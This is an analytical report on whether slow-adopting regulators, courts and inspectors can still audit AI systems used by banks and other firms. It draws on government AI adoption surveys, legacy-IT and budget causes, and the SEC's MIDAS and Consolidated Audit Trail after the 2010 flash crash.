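# Overseeing AI when regulators, courts and inspectors are slow to adopt technology

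## The argument that slow adopters cannot oversee fast ones

Governments check how organisations behave through several kinds of public body, here called overseers. Bank regulators examine lenders, labour inspectors visit workplaces, audit offices review ministries' accounts, and courts decide disputes on the evidence the parties bring.

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of the conduct that overseers check. A bank may use a model to score loan applicants, and a hospital may use one to rank patients by risk. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a developer is the company that builds and supplies the system. Overseers can also use AI to search documents or choose whom to inspect, but many adopted earlier digital technology late and seem to be doing the same with AI. The adoption gap is the difference between overseers' adoption of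 a technology and that of the organisations they oversee.

The worry is that this gap disables oversight. To audit a system is to check it, or its use, against a stated standard, on evidence that the auditor can test. A regulator that works from spreadsheets while the bank runs hundreds of models may be unable to do that. Spelled out, the worry is an argument with three premises:

1. Overseers adopt new technology later than the organisations they oversee.
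2. A body that does not use a technology cannot audit it.
3. The adoption gap does not close by itself.

So oversight of AI fails for lasting, structural reasons, such as pay rules, procurement and budgets, which one good hire or one purchase does not fix.

### Who makes the argument

Vaintrob (2025) comes close to this argument in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, which argued that the US federal government is falling behind private firms in adopting AI and will probably fall further. Most of the causes predate AI: scarce technical staff, convoluted procurement, outdated IT, and officials who gain little from successful experiments but risk a good deal if they fail. Firms that succeed with AI, meanwhile, gain money and experience that make further adoption easier. Vaintrob feared that AI companies might take consequential actions without regulators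 understanding them, but allowed that the gap might stop growing, for example if AI progress plateaus or the government makes adoption a top national priority.

Vaintrob's recommendations include buying vetted systems faster, paying technical staff better, repairing government data, and testing in-house at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency. But a government that relies on AI may oversee AI companies less well, especially if it has few suppliers to choose from, so Vaintrob suggests looking for ways to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. Vaintrob also suggests building up outside auditors who could stand in for the government if it never catches up.

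Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reached a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. Caputo argues that procurement, civil service rules and tight budgets all hold US agencies back, but that the deeper cause is accumulated procedure. To redesign its work, an agency has to change workflows fixed by regulation, and each change gives somebody grounds to sue. Some firms also benefit from agencies' incapacity. Tax-software companies, for example, have lobbied against simpler filing systems. As a result, regulated firms work with tools "that regulators cannot match", and agencies that do not understand how firms operate cannot oversee them effectively.

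Caputo's remedies, however, concern the agencies' own AI. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system they use, the law would specify when a model update needs new public process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. These measures might well help an agency adopt AI and defend that use in court, but they would not let the agency see how a bank's model works.

Both writers argue that slow adoption leads to weak oversight without measuring the link. Vaintrob's indicators compare the public sector with the private sector or the general public, rather than a particular regulator with the firms it supervises.

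### Why a late adopter might stay late

The standard account of late adoption comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) described how new practices spread. A few people try a practice, others learn from them, and uptake speeds up, then slows when few people are left to adopt it. The share of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve. If a technology takes six years to go from a tenth of firms to nine tenths, and overseers follow the same curve three years behind, the gap between them is widest when three quarters of firms and one quarter of overseers use it. After that the gap shrinks to nothing.

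Diffusion alone therefore suggests that overseers adopt technology late but eventually catch up. A lasting gap needs another explanation. One possibility is that new AI models arrive every few months, and each may start a new round of adoption before overseers have finished the last. Another is that falling behind makes catching up harder.

That second idea has a well-known source in management research, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Among other evidence, they cited an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

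They called one consequence of this "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field misses the signs that it should invest. When it does notice, its ignorance makes each step more expensive, so staying out can be rational. The firm cannot simply buy the knowledge it lacks, because much of that knowledge concerns its own routines, new technical staff take a long time to become useful, and one expert who follows the field achieves little if colleagues cannot understand the explanation.

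Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies that do research for profit, though it is easy to apply their argument to regulators. In their account, absorptive capacity depends mainly on related knowledge, and using a technology is only one way to get that knowledge. A statistician who has spent ten years examining credit models in detail may have plenty of absorptive capacity without ever having deployed one.

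History doesn't support a strong version of lockout either. Caputo's own account begins in 1887, when the railways had overwhelmed the existing institutions and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, with expert staff, statistics and the telegraph, to control them. So an overseer can catch up if someone builds it to do so. It is less clear whether political will is enough. Three consecutive US administrations made AI adoption a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Yet Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argued that the Department of Government Efficiency's 2025 modernisation drive may have made adoption harder.

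People often confuse the adoption gap with the "pacing problem", a term that the legal scholar Gary Marchant helped to establish for the way law trails technology. Marchant was mainly concerned that statutes assume a static world and that legislatures, agencies and courts are slow to revise them. The adoption gap concerns the staff and equipment of whoever applies the rules. A parliament could rewrite its AI statute quickly and inspectors would still have the same tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that better drafting of the EU's AI Act will not let regulators monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) unless regulators also have staff, money and technical infrastructure.

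### What an audit requires

An overseer that wants to audit an AI system needs five things, and AI tools come under only one of them.

- **Legal power:** a right to demand the audit and to act on the result.
- **Access to evidence:** the system itself, its records or the people who run it, in enough detail for a fault to show.
- **Skill:** staff who know what to ask and can judge the answer.
- **Tools:** software, computing power and usable data, at the scale of the job.
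- **An incentive to report the truth:** an auditor who does not lose money, work or standing by finding a fault.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list: reviewers need expertise, authority, practical capacity to act and sufficiently complete information. It warns that oversight otherwise becomes formal compliance. Incentives also matter, including the overseers' own, but the list leaves them out. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues wrote in about 2023 that no US agency was well placed to audit AI, and that relying on outside auditors meant trusting their independence and accuracy, both notoriously difficult to ensure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with oversight of AI research, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that happens, since organisations may skip it to save money or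 out of negligence.

An adoption gap is first a lack of tools, and it may turn into a lack of skill through its effect on absorptive capacity. It does not directly affect legal power or access. A regulator with the best models still cannot examine records that a bank may lawfully withhold. Conversely, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and then be unable to tell whether it has complied. That regulator has the power, and perhaps the documents, but lacks the skill or tools to test them.

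Overseers can also lack skill when their equipment is up to date. Caputo recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens told colleagues during a 1984 case on air pollution rules that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". The Supreme Court had ample legal power, and a faster computer would not have cleared up his confusion.

### How much weaker an 18-month lag makes the tools

The argument has a gap between premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is only that overseers adopt technology late, while premise 2 is about a body that does not use it. A late adopter does use AI, but an older version, so the conclusion follows only if that version is too weak for oversight.

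One way to measure the difference is the "time horizon" published by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Eighteen months contain five doublings, so an overseer 18 months behind works with tools whose horizon is shorter by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. In general, a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months give a factor of 2 to the power L/D.

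The formula shows that an agency can end up much further behind than before even if its delay stays the same. In January, METR (2026) still gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. At that rate, an 18-month lag puts an agency behind by a factor of six to eight.

Vaintrob claims that a fixed lag turns into a growing capability gap when progress is faster than linear. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the gap grows when measured as a difference but not as a ratio. For example, if the newest tools can manage a 32-hour task and the overseer's tools a one-hour task, one doubling later the figures are 64 hours and two hours. The difference has grown from 31 hours to 62, while the ratio is still 32.

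This does not make the overseer 32 times worse at auditing. METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that people can hand over, and that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that the jump from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

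The doubling time looks fairly reliable, because it changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Even so, an error of 10% would put the growth factor over the 18-month lag anywhere from about 23 to 47. Applying benchmark results to the workplace is less reliable. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded on its own real work. That discrepancy is as large as the growth over the whole lag.

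METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This smaller result may be the most relevant one for auditors, because designing tests is a large part of their job. An overseer using last year's model is perhaps at very little disadvantage in that part of the work.

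### An examiner without AI

A fairly ordinary case casts doubt on premise 2. A bank uses a machine-learning model to decide loan applications. An examiner at the regulator, who has a spreadsheet and no AI, suspects that the model marks down applicants from one part of town. The examiner writes 400 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair have the same income, debts, job and repayment history, but one has an address in district A and the other in district B. The regulator orders the bank to run all 800 through the model.

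Suppose the model approves both applicants in 250 pairs and refuses both in 90. In the remaining 60 pairs, it approves only the applicant from A 45 times and only the applicant from B 15 times. Its overall approval rates are therefore 74% for A and 66% for B. A model that ignored addresses and always gave the same answer to the same application would not have split any pairs. If address mattered but favoured neither district, the 60 would divide roughly 30 to 30, and chance would produce a division as lopsided as 45 to 15 less than once in a thousand tries.

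That is a good audit. Civil-rights groups in the United States used a similar method when they sent matched testers to landlords, long before lenders had machine learning. The audit required legal power, access to the live model and some undergraduate statistics. The examiner never saw the code and could not have explained how the model works. Premise 2 is therefore false as a universal claim.

The argument probably does hold for continuous monitoring and very wide searches, which an overseer without modern tools cannot do. The examiner found this fault because they already suspected it. Without a suspicion to start from, an examiner facing an application form with 20 yes-or-no traits would have 190 pairs of traits and just over a million full combinations to check, too many to do by hand. The bank might also retrain the model next month, which would put the result out of date, or learn to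 recognise the test applications. Faults that arise when many firms rely on the same model may not show up at any single firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that overseers will have to watch systems while they operate, and that this is only really possible through automation.

### What would count as evidence

To test the claim that overseers adopt late, it is more useful to ask each overseer and the deployers it oversees the same questions than to rely on government-wide averages, because some deployers are slow too. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people working in critical infrastructure said that planning and regulatory cycles of four or five years held back AI, and that employees meanwhile used tools their employers had not approved. A utilities regulator might adopt AI about as quickly as companies like these. Unapproved use also means that official adoption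 figures can be misleading, possibly for both overseers and deployers.

The strongest evidence that non-users cannot audit would be a case in which an overseer with power, access, skill and a reason to be honest missed a fault because it lacked the tools, then found the fault once it had them. Non-users who catch faults are evidence against the claim. So are well-equipped overseers who miss them, because a lack of tools cannot explain their failures.

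A lag that outlasts new money, mandates and changes of government would support the claim that the gap persists. An overseer that caught up after a new law or a larger budget would show that the gap can close, though not that it closes by itself. The distinction matters for policy because a gap that funding can close is a much more tractable problem than lockout.

Even if all three premises are true, a particular failure may have a cause other than slow adoption. Guha and colleagues separate institutional feasibility (whether government has the capacity to run a scheme) from technical feasibility (whether anyone knows how to do what the scheme requires). For example, experts still disagree over how to measure fairness. An audit that fails because there is no agreed standard would have failed even if the fastest adopter in government had run it.

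## How far public bodies lag in digital technology and AI

Most figures on public bodies' use of AI combine regulators and courts with the rest of government, including health services, armies and benefit offices. They are therefore only a rough test of the first premise, that overseers are slow to adopt technology.

### Counts of AI use in government

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI use cases. By Brookings' count, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 in 2025, up from 710 at 21 agencies in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the increase, but agencies probably also expanded their use of AI a good deal.

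Five large agencies account for over half of these projects. In 2025, large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) listed an average of 211 projects each, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies (under 1,000 employees) five. A year earlier the averages were 114, 32 and four. The gap matters for oversight because many regulators are not large. The Securities and Exchange Commission is midsize, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission is small. But the gap partly reflects headcount. An agency with 500 staff and five projects has more projects per employee than one with 60,000 staff and 211 projects.

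Nearly 60% of the projects for which agencies gave a status were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the same share holds for the rest, only about 1,500 were in full operation. The inventories are rough because agencies report on themselves, some listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and the Defense Department is exempt.

The widest international survey is the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). Of 36 member countries, 86% used AI in government's internal processes and 75% in public services, up from 70% and 67% in the 2023 survey. Only 36% used it in policymaking and 33% in oversight and accountability. According to the OECD, this is because policymaking and oversight involve contestable judgements and need data from several bodies, with stronger checks on quality, whereas sorting documents is structured and fairly safe.

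That supports the first premise only indirectly, because the OECD uses "oversight" to mean accountability within the public sector, such as checking government purchases for fraud. It did not ask about supervising banks or hospitals. The data stop at the end of 2024, and the United States and Germany did not take part.

Governments do not seem to learn to check AI by using it. Only 31% of the OECD countries audit their own AI systems after deployment. In the US inventories, more than 85% of the deployed projects that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about risk controls. Suppliers may hold some of the missing information, since contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed projects for which agencies described the development.

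### Public and private employees compared

None of these figures can be compared directly with figures for private firms. Business surveys usually report either the share of firms that use AI or the share of workers, and the two can differ greatly. If one company employs 910 people, nine others employ ten each, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of companies use AI but 91% of employees work for a company that does. Gallup, the polling company, confuses the two measures. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, then a few lines later gives the figure as 49% of organisations.

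A fairer comparison comes from asking public and private employees the same questions, as Gallup did in the last quarter of 2025. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reported these results:

| US employees, late 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
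| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

In the first row, government is slightly ahead. Only 17% of public employees had used AI at work in mid-2023, so they have taken it up quickly. Makridis suggests that this is because chatbots are cheap and need little training or IT support, so an analyst can start using one without waiting for the agency. These figures are good evidence against a strong version of the first premise. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a survey with an even higher figure, though the public servants surveyed doubted how effectively their governments were deploying AI.

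The rough equality in the table makes government look better than it should, because a larger share of its employees work in offices, where AI use is highest. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently, nearly twice the public-sector rate. But bank examiners are also office workers and may well use AI more than the average public employee, so the gap between examiners and bankers is probably smaller.

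The public sector is still well behind on the measure in the bottom row, which matters more for audits. An employee with a chatbot can summarise a bank's policy documents, but to search several million loan records, an organisation has to connect a tool to the data, pay for it and approve it.

### Regulators' own readiness

*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, the main study of regulators, is now mostly of historical interest because it came out in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. The UK's Office for AI commissioned it from The Alan Turing Institute. The researchers wanted a survey that would track every UK regulator's readiness for AI, but found that nobody had a full list of regulators. They compiled their own, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, according to *Are regulators fit for AI*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They then tried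 out the survey and interviewed staff at small, medium and large regulators.

Interviewees described gaps in both regulating AI and using it. Some gaps were in individual skills and some in coordination between regulators, but the most prominent were organisational. The researchers said regulators lacked "absorptive capacity", Cohen and Levinthal's term, while regulators themselves mostly blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. The researchers also argued that a regulator should use AI in the way it tells others to, partly to protect its credibility. They proposed a shared hub at an independent institution to train staff and build tools for regulators of all sizes.

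These interviews are limited evidence of an adoption gap. The interviewees described how unready they felt, and nobody asked the firms they regulated the same questions. The interviewees also had some reason to say yes when asked whether they would benefit from shared resources.

Since then, basic tools have become common. The DRCF, a forum in which the UK's competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct regulators work together on digital matters, says all four have given staff AI productivity tools. Ministers have asked 19 regulators to publish plans and report progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*. Those plans are about supporting safe innovation, however, and a regulator could write a good one without employing anyone who can test a model. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete,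 UK govt says* (2026) reported further funding for regulators' own AI capabilities, though the government had completed only some of the regulatory tasks in its AI plan. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office still lists regulators' capacity and skills among the problems it has to address.

Some overseers moved early. By 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had a data unit that built machine-learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law online, and Denmark's competition regulator had a tool for detecting collusion between bidders for public contracts. Tax authorities were also early adopters. In Brazil, a system called Alice scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error, a search too wide for an examiner with a spreadsheet. The OECD reports that Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth about €4.15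 billion. It also reports that the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to eight.

Not every overseer is slow to adopt technology. Some use systems that look for suspicious patterns in transactions, documents or websites. An agency that can do this has data, computing power and some technical staff, which would help it audit a bank's credit model. But it would still need access to the model and people who know how such models fail.

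### Causes that have outlasted reform

If an inspectorate wants an AI tool to search its case files for repeat offenders, its first problem is often that the files are in a legacy system, meaning old software or hardware that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. The *State of digital government review* (2025), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), drew on a survey of 120 public organisations. Central government organisations classed an average of 28% of their systems as legacy, ranging from 10% to 60%. Some of the tax authority's systems are written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and need extra software to share data. Seven in ten survey respondents said their organisation's data was poorly coordinated.

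Maintaining old systems also uses up money that could replace them. Upkeep takes 70–85% of the technology budget at some British bodies, among them the benefits department and NHS England, against 67–70% in heavily regulated private industries. The ranges meet at 70%, so a bank with decades of old software may have a similar problem. The US government spends about 80% of its IT budget of more than $100 billion on running existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

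Audits by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) show how slowly federal agencies replace old systems. In 2019 GAO identified the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. By 2025 agencies had finished work on three, FedScoop reported, and the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) named 11 critical systems and found complete modernisation plans for only three. The British record is similar. The UK National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 cross-government digital strategies in 25 years, all of which tried to deal with legacy systems. The main criminal records database dated from 1974.

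The 2026 updates show little progress in tracking legacy systems. In *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) said that the 28% figure was still the latest and that the science department held no central record of all departments' plans for their riskiest systems. Mian (2026), the department's top official, postponed a new measure of legacy costs from January to autumn 2026 in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*. DSIT (2026) said in *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* that its 2024 data were too incomplete to rank legacy systems across the whole government. Without such a ranking, it is hard to see how the Treasury could send money to the worst systems first.

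Next, the inspectorate needs a budget. US agencies begin preparing their requests a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, as Brookings notes, so an agency may spend money up to 30 months after first planning for it. If METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of software tasks that AI can manage will double about eight times in that period. An agency can ask for a general sum and choose the product later, but it still has to justify the sum by forecasting what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.

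British departments have a different problem, in that too little of their digital funding is for running costs. Governments used to buy software outright from capital budgets, but now they mostly rent it and pay from running-cost budgets. DSIT's review found that these budgets supplied less than half of central government's digital funding, against 78% at comparable organisations. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) put the share at 43–46% and called for 75%. Departments also divert money meant for repairs, and half of the respondents to DSIT's survey said this happened frequently. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to use such money to keep up with new policy on electric vehicles.

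Governments have tried to protect this money, with limited results so far. The UK Treasury has ringfenced some funds for cyber security and legacy systems, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025), though Mian's letter also delayed full tracking of that money until autumn 2026. The United States has a Technology Modernization Fund outside the usual budget cycle. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of them were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but actual savings were $13.5 million, about 1% of the money invested. Savings are not the only reason to replace an old system, but agencies are generally expected to repay the fund, which may deter some from applying.

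The inspectorate also needs technical staff. DSIT's review found that civil service cyber specialists earn 35% less than their private-sector peers and technical architects 36% less, a difference of £30,000 a year. The gap for software developers is only 10%, so pay limits matter much more for some jobs than others. The share of digital recruitment campaigns that failed rose from 22% in 2019 to about half in 2024. In the United States, security clearances also lengthen hiring, and good candidates may take other jobs while they wait.

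Headcount limits make the problem worse because they push departments towards contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent employees. When their contracts end, contractors take what they have learned about the organisation's systems with them. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, this is the knowledge an organisation most needs to absorb the next technology.

Staffing may be easier to change than the other causes. The share of UK civil servants in digital jobs had doubled from 3% in 2021 to around 6% by the time of DSIT's review. Many agencies and arm's-length bodies, a group that includes numerous regulators, already employed a larger share than comparable organisations. In a July letter, Mian (2026) put the current share at about 5% and the aim at 10% by 2030, with pay reform planned for 2026/27. Mian also admitted that the government had no clear forecast of its demand for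 AI skills.

Finally, somebody has to accept the risk of a public mistake. An official can trace how an ordinary database produced an odd result, but may be unable to reconstruct why an AI model flagged a person for investigation, and that person can challenge the decision in court or through their elected representative. A failed automated system in the Netherlands helped to bring down a government. The rewards for success are much smaller. DSIT's review concluded that public-sector leaders are not paid, promoted or valued for digitising services. The UK Treasury wants a clear case on costs and benefits before it funds AI, yet only 8% of AI projects could show measurable benefits and only 16% could show a forecast of costs.

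Supportive managers can reduce this caution. In Makridis's data, among public employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% of those with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those without, though managers may have been more supportive where AI was already useful. The legal exposure is likely to last, and probably should. People can challenge a wrong decision because the law requires public bodies to justify what they do, and few would want to give up that protection so that agencies could buy software sooner.

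### Causes that governments have reduced

Governments have made more progress with purchasing and security approval. US rules were designed for software that seldom changes. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, required a large package of evidence at the start. Each agency then made its own security assessment, which a major update could reopen. This process is poorly suited to AI models that developers replace every few months.

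FedRAMP 20x, a revised version of FedRAMP, aims to speed up approval and drop the rule that a supplier must first find an agency to sponsor it. Through OneGov, the government negotiates software prices once on behalf of all agencies, and a shared platform, USAi, lets agencies experiment with AI without each buying its own system. Brookings credits FedRAMP 20x and USAi with lowering the barriers to approval. Small regulators probably gain most from changes like these because they have the fewest lawyers and purchasing staff. But the general procurement code is still in place, and so is a law that can make an agency wait six to nine months for permission to survey its users.

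Only 21 of the 36 OECD countries give their agencies central help with buying AI. Britain has a purchasing system with 598 AI suppliers, but Mian's May letter announced that a new framework for buying AI would be delayed from January to September 2026. The UK Government Digital Service's *Quarterly report January–March 2026* (2026) announced a delay until the summer for the first research phase of a shared portal for digital tools and AI.

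Reforms can also be reversed, as US hiring shows. The Biden administration began recruiting AI specialists and expected to hire about 250 by summer 2024 and another 500 over the following year. Agencies advertised 318 jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021, and a third of all such advertisements used faster hiring routes. In early 2025, the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Recent recruits were among the easiest to dismiss, because federal employees can spend up to three years on probation. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its assessment in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

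## Financial regulators from the 2010 flash crash to AI in banking

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points before regaining its losses, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Much of the trading was between computers that placed and cancelled orders in thousandths of a second. Two regulators had to find out what had happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date.

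The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) contains preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The final report blamed one large sale, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explained. An investor wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 "E-minis", which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The investor's algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume rises in a panic, so the algorithm sold faster as the market got worse. It would sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 were traded.

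### Why the reconstruction took months

The SEC can legally demand records from any exchange or broker it oversees, but no single record covered the whole market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources regulators had instead. The oldest was the "blue sheets", questionnaires to brokers that went from paper to an electronic format in the late 1980s. Blue sheets include customers' names but list only completed trades, so they leave out every order that a trader changed or cancelled. Regulators also had an audit trail for Nasdaq-listed shares, another for options, and various feeds and reports from individual exchanges.

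The consolidated tape, the public record of prices, was no substitute because it gave the best price on each exchange but not the orders waiting behind it. Suppose buyers bid for 500 shares at $20.00 and another 40,000 at prices down to $19.50. The tape shows only the 500. If the other buyers withdraw, the tape stays the same, but the next person to sell 1,000 shares may get far less than $19.50 for some of them. Investigators need to see those withdrawals to explain a sudden collapse.

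Investigators therefore had to combine the sources by converting the records to one format and then matching them on shared details, such as an order number. Where sources shared no such detail, or only a vague one, staff had to link the records by hand. The SEC calls the process cumbersome, slow and prone to error. The futures records added to the work because about 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. that day.

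The five months that regulators took to report on the 2010 crash may not have been long enough. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. The 2010 report had not identified his trading. People still disagree about how much he contributed, but the episode suggests that the regulators' limited view of the market led them to miss relevant trading as well as slowing their work.

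### MIDAS, the system the SEC bought

As a quicker remedy, the SEC awarded Tradeworx, a New Jersey company, a $2.5 million contract on 7 June 2012 to collect and analyse market data, according to its award notice, *Market Data Solution* (2012). The resulting Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) was running in 2013 and gave the SEC its first data on every order displayed on the national exchanges, according to Flanagan's *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure* (2014).

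MIDAS collects the detailed order feeds that exchanges already sold to fast traders, so it didn't need any new data. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) puts the volume at about a billion records a day, each timestamped to the microsecond (a millionth of a second). Because the feeds include every new order, change, cancellation and trade, staff can replay them to see which orders were waiting at any moment. They can also study thousands of stocks over a year, which may involve 100 billion records at a time.

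This is an unusually clear case of an adoption gap. The firms were using commercially available evidence that their regulator was not using. The SEC took two years after the crash to sign a contract, then closed that part of the gap in roughly a year.

Tradeworx was a high-frequency trading firm, so by buying its system the SEC was relying on a company under its own jurisdiction. WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* raised this conflict of interest. In a notice, the SEC (2017) said it intended to give Tradeworx another MIDAS contract without competition. The work passed to a different company, MayStreet, only when MayStreet bought the business that ran the system, according to Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019). This is a modest precedent for Vaintrob's worry that governments may come to depend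 on a few AI suppliers.

The exchange feeds that MIDAS uses also do not identify the traders. An SEC analyst can see that orders for 40,000 shares vanished within ten milliseconds, but not whether they belonged to one trader or to 50. Somebody who manipulates a price through accounts at several brokers would be hard to spot.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail, the system the SEC ordered

The Consolidated Audit Trail was meant to remove that blind spot. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted the rule requiring it, Rule 613, on 11 July 2012. The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokers, to build the trail together.

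Everyone who handles an order has to report it to a central database. Say a fund asks broker A to buy 10,000 shares. Broker A sends 6,000 to one exchange and passes the other 4,000 to broker B, which sends them to a second exchange. Both brokers and both exchanges report what they did, with an identifier for their part of the order, and the database uses the identifiers to link the reports, from the fund's request to the final trades. A separate code lets regulators follow one customer across brokers. They can then look for "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Blue sheets cannot reveal spoofing because they omit cancelled orders.

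The exchanges and FINRA had to agree on a plan for the audit trail, and the SEC approved it only in November 2016. They hired Thesys, an affiliate of Tradeworx that later ran MIDAS, and then replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019. In May 2020 the SEC set four deadlines. If the exchanges missed one, they could recover less of their spending from brokers, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The exchanges reported the trail complete on 15 July 2024, twelve years after the rule and fourteen after the crash.

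It also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and after some cost-cutting the 2026 budget was still about $156 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

Much of the increase came from growth in market activity, though. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If a record and an event are roughly the same thing, the planned cost was $3.82 per million, while the 2025 budget is about $1.61 per million at 2024 volumes. Cheaper computing would have produced some of that saving anyway. An overseer that spends twelve years building a tool has to guess what firms will be doing when it is finished, and the main planning error here seems to have been underestimating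 how fast automated trading would grow. The options markets produced 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025.

### Lawsuits and the position in late 2026

Most of the legal disputes have been over who pays for the audit trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost between exchanges and brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's approval in July 2025. The court found that the SEC had not explained why exchanges should be allowed to pass their own share on to brokers, and had left the trail's actual costs out of its economic analysis. It did not object to the formula itself. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) put the fees at stake in the billions of dollars.

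The company that runs the trail stopped sending invoices in November 2025 and warned that it might be unable to keep operating. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula as a stopgap, under which nobody may bill brokers after 31 March 2028. Citadel Securities and the trade group went back to court within days. SIFMA, a larger trade association, filed a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) asking to support them. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all.

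The other dispute has been over privacy. Investors' groups and firms feared that hackers or officials would misuse a database of everyone who trades shares. The SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers in 2020 and most names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it ended the collection of customer details. Regulators can still follow a customer's code through the trail, but to learn whose code it is, they must go back to the electronic blue sheets, a system from the 1980s, or ask the broker.

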